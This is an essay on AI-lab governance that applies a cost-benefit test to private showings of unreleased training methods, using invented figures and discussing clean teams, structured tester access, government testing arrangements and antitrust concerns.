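A hypothetical laboratory has a new training method that puts it six months ahead of its rivals. A cloud company that also builds models offers it a $400 million discount on computing power in exchange for showing the company's engineers how the method works. The laboratory estimates a 60% chance that the company will use the method, which would shorten the laboratory's lead by three months. It values each month at $150 million and estimates the harm to others at $20 million.

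The expected loss is 0.6 × 3 × $150 million, or $270 million. Adding H brings the total to $290 million, which is less than the $400 million on offer, so the laboratory should go ahead. If the engineers are good enough to cut its lead by five months, the total rises to $470 million and the laboratory should refuse.

Now suppose the method also makes models much better at breaking into computer systems, and the showing would raise the chance of a $50 billion cyberattack by one percentage point. H becomes $500 million and the total is $770 million, far more than the discount. Even an increase of 0.3 percentage points would make H $150 million and change the answer to no. Nobody can estimate such a small change in risk with any confidence. When the answer depends on such an estimate, the developer should hold back the dangerous part or cancel the showing, unless people with no interest in the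 deal also think the risk is low.

A firm left to itself will count too little of H because other people bear most of it. Victims of a cyberattack would struggle to trace it to a meeting between two companies, and a court cannot make a company pay more than it has. If the laboratory expects to pay only 2% of the damage, it will enter $10 million instead of $500 million and approve the visit. Its staff may also tell themselves that a rival would have given the method away anyway. The laboratory can correct for this by entering the whole harm, no matter who bears it, and having someone outside the negotiations estimate it.

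Companies undercount benefits to others in the same way. If a showing prevents more harm than it risks, H is negative, and a developer that ignores H may refuse to share something the public badly needs.

### Clean teams and structured access

Companies discussing a merger are often competitors, but each has to see the other's confidential figures. They commonly use a clean team, which the law firm WilmerHale (2018) defines as staff who are not involved in day-to-day competitive decisions. The team studies the figures and gives colleagues only a summary that hides the sensitive details.

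FTC staff recommend much of the procedure above in their guidance. They advise companies to share as little as the task requires and to save the most detailed material for the later stages, when fewer bidders remain. They also advise companies to check whether a bidder could piece together a secret from several documents, to block downloads, and to require bidders to destroy the material afterwards, including their own analyses of it.

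But the FTC's rule for choosing the team is too loose for research. It excludes anyone responsible for competitive planning, pricing or strategy, because the regulator worries that rivals will coordinate. That would have kept Jobs out of PARC but perhaps not Atkinson, the programmer who learned the most there. An AI developer should also exclude anyone who builds competing models. And because the team's members will remember what they saw, the visiting company should keep them from working on competing models for several months afterwards.

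Structured access means letting outsiders test a model through a controlled connection without giving them its weights. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels for people who test models for dangerous abilities:

| Level | What testers can do | What the developer tells them | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Put questions to the model and read its output | Very little | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
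| 2 | Also see some of what happens inside the model | A good deal | A large jump in ability |
| 3 | Examine the whole model and train it further | Almost everything relevant | A release that depends on the test results |

They recommend safeguards from other industries, such as temporary accounts, records of everything a tester opens, and rooms where people can read documents but not take them away.

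Charnock and colleagues want developers to give testers more access, and would probably find the procedure here too cautious. They note that two outside groups had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Testers who are short of time or information may miss a dangerous ability. The researchers consider leaks unlikely and think safeguards can deal with most of the risk.

They are right that refusing access has a downside, which a developer who thinks only about leaks can miss when applying the test. If a tester would probably find a serious flaw, the harm this prevents should be subtracted from H. Their confidence about leaks is less convincing. They acknowledge that testers who work for several laboratories could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another, and audit trails will not catch that.

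The problem may soon become more common. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have each promised to hire an external safety auditor by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The promises are voluntary, and the companies have set no date for the auditors to finish. If two of the companies choose the same firm, they should insist on separate teams.

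### Four viewers

The table applies the test to other visitors to the invented laboratory, still assuming that a month's lead is worth $150 million. All amounts are invented and in millions of dollars.

| Viewer | B | p × m × V | H | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investor that also builds models | 400 | 0.6 × 3 × 150 = 270 | 20 | Show |
| Customer that puts questions to the model | 10 | 0.02 × 1 × 150 = 3 | 1 | Show |
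| Customer that wants a copy of the weights | 10 | 0.1 × 3 × 150 = 45 | 20 | Refuse |
| Government tester | 20 | 0.01 × 3 × 150 = 4.5 | −50 | Show |
| Competing laboratory that wants a safety finding | 5 | 1 × 0.1 × 150 = 15 | −100 | Show |

The investor offers the most money and has the staff best able to copy the work. The laboratory should show its results first, since they are enough for an investor to judge whether the research is promising. It should explain the method only after the investor has committed the money, and only to a clean team. If the investor also wants the weights, as Microsoft did from OpenAI, the laboratory needs to rerun the test with a much larger m.

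Customers mainly need to know whether the model can do their work, so its answers to their own problems should be enough. Mistral's experience with a leaked model is a good reason not to give them the weights.

The US government may also help choose the customers. The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) set up a voluntary scheme in which developers and officials select "trusted partners" for early access to models with advanced hacking abilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the lack of published criteria for choosing them. A developer should therefore check for itself whether a proposed partner builds competing models.

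For government testers, p is small because they do not sell AI models. Under the same order, officials can have a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, subject to rules on confidentiality, insider threats and intellectual property. But as of September, the White House had not released the detailed framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

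Testers may also receive an unusually dangerous version of the model. MeriTalk reports that in May 2026 the Commerce Department's testing centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it already had with OpenAI and Anthropic. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* explains that developers may supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed. This helps testers see what the model can really do, but it also makes a leak worse, so the developer should keep that version on closely guarded computers.

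The developer also needs to know who else will learn the results. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that a White House office had asked staff at the American centre to report to it informally, which raised concerns about their independence. Governments can also disagree about who may see unreleased models. The Trump administration asked American developers not to give theirs to Britain's AI Security Institute, then dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

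The competing laboratory is the only case in the table where the public interest and the developer's own interest conflict. If the developer ignores H, it expects a return of $5 million and a loss of $15 million, so it refuses. If it counts the harm its rival could avoid by knowing the finding, sharing is clearly right. It should give the rival the finding and enough of the method to check it, but no more of its training recipe than the check requires.

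Lawyers should still plan the meeting. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported OpenAI's statement in September 2026 that it was working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Less than a week later, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) described a suit accusing four AI companies of coordinating to slow development, at the expense of paying subscribers. The suit doesn't prove that they did, but it is a good reason to keep release dates and prices off the agenda. While reviewing a proposed merger involving a hair transplant company, the FTC once found that the two companies' chief executives had repeatedly exchanged product plans and price floors. It brought a case against the hair transplant company over those exchanges, though it did not challenge the merger.

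Experts disagree about whether the law should change. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether companies that slow their releases for safety need special protection or whether existing law is enough. Hanley and Rao, in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse and propose rules for the safety talks instead. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own safety standards body, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It could collect each laboratory's findings and pass them on without the commercial details, much like the independent agent that the FTC suggests merging companies use. Publishing the findings, as Google did with its Gemini 4 Argon results, is even simpler.

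### Would this much caution do more harm than good?

The main objection is that these steps would slow useful collaboration and drive researchers away. PARC attracted talented researchers partly because it left them alone, and they might not have stayed if they had needed to fill out a form for every visitor. Xerox also lost customers by keeping too much of the Star's technology to itself. A laboratory that distrusts every outsider will miss visitors who could help solve its problems, and its best researchers can leave for a competitor.

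Much of this is true, but the procedure applies to private showings of unreleased work, and researchers who want openness usually want to publish. A paper gives them credit and lets everyone use the idea, while a private demonstration benefits only the visitor. Goldberg, who fought hardest against the showing to Apple, later told the Computer History Museum that the demonstration prompted her to try to make Smalltalk public. Her positions were consistent, because if Apple was going to have the ideas anyway, other people might as well have them too.

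Tesler's departure also suggests that a lack of secrecy was not Xerox's main problem. He started looking for another job after Xerox had, in his words, "hopelessly ignored" the NoteTaker portable computer. "I don't want to ever go through this again," he remembered thinking. Xerox might have kept him by deciding to sell the NoteTaker, but not by setting stricter rules for visitors.

The delay is a fairer complaint, but a developer can limit it. If the visitor already knows everything on the programme, the developer can skip the rest of the paperwork. For other visits, the person in charge could have five working days to object. If they don't, the showing goes ahead unless it could seriously harm other people. Some visitors will still go elsewhere, and the developer should record these lost visits alongside the approved ones to tell whether the rules do more harm than good.
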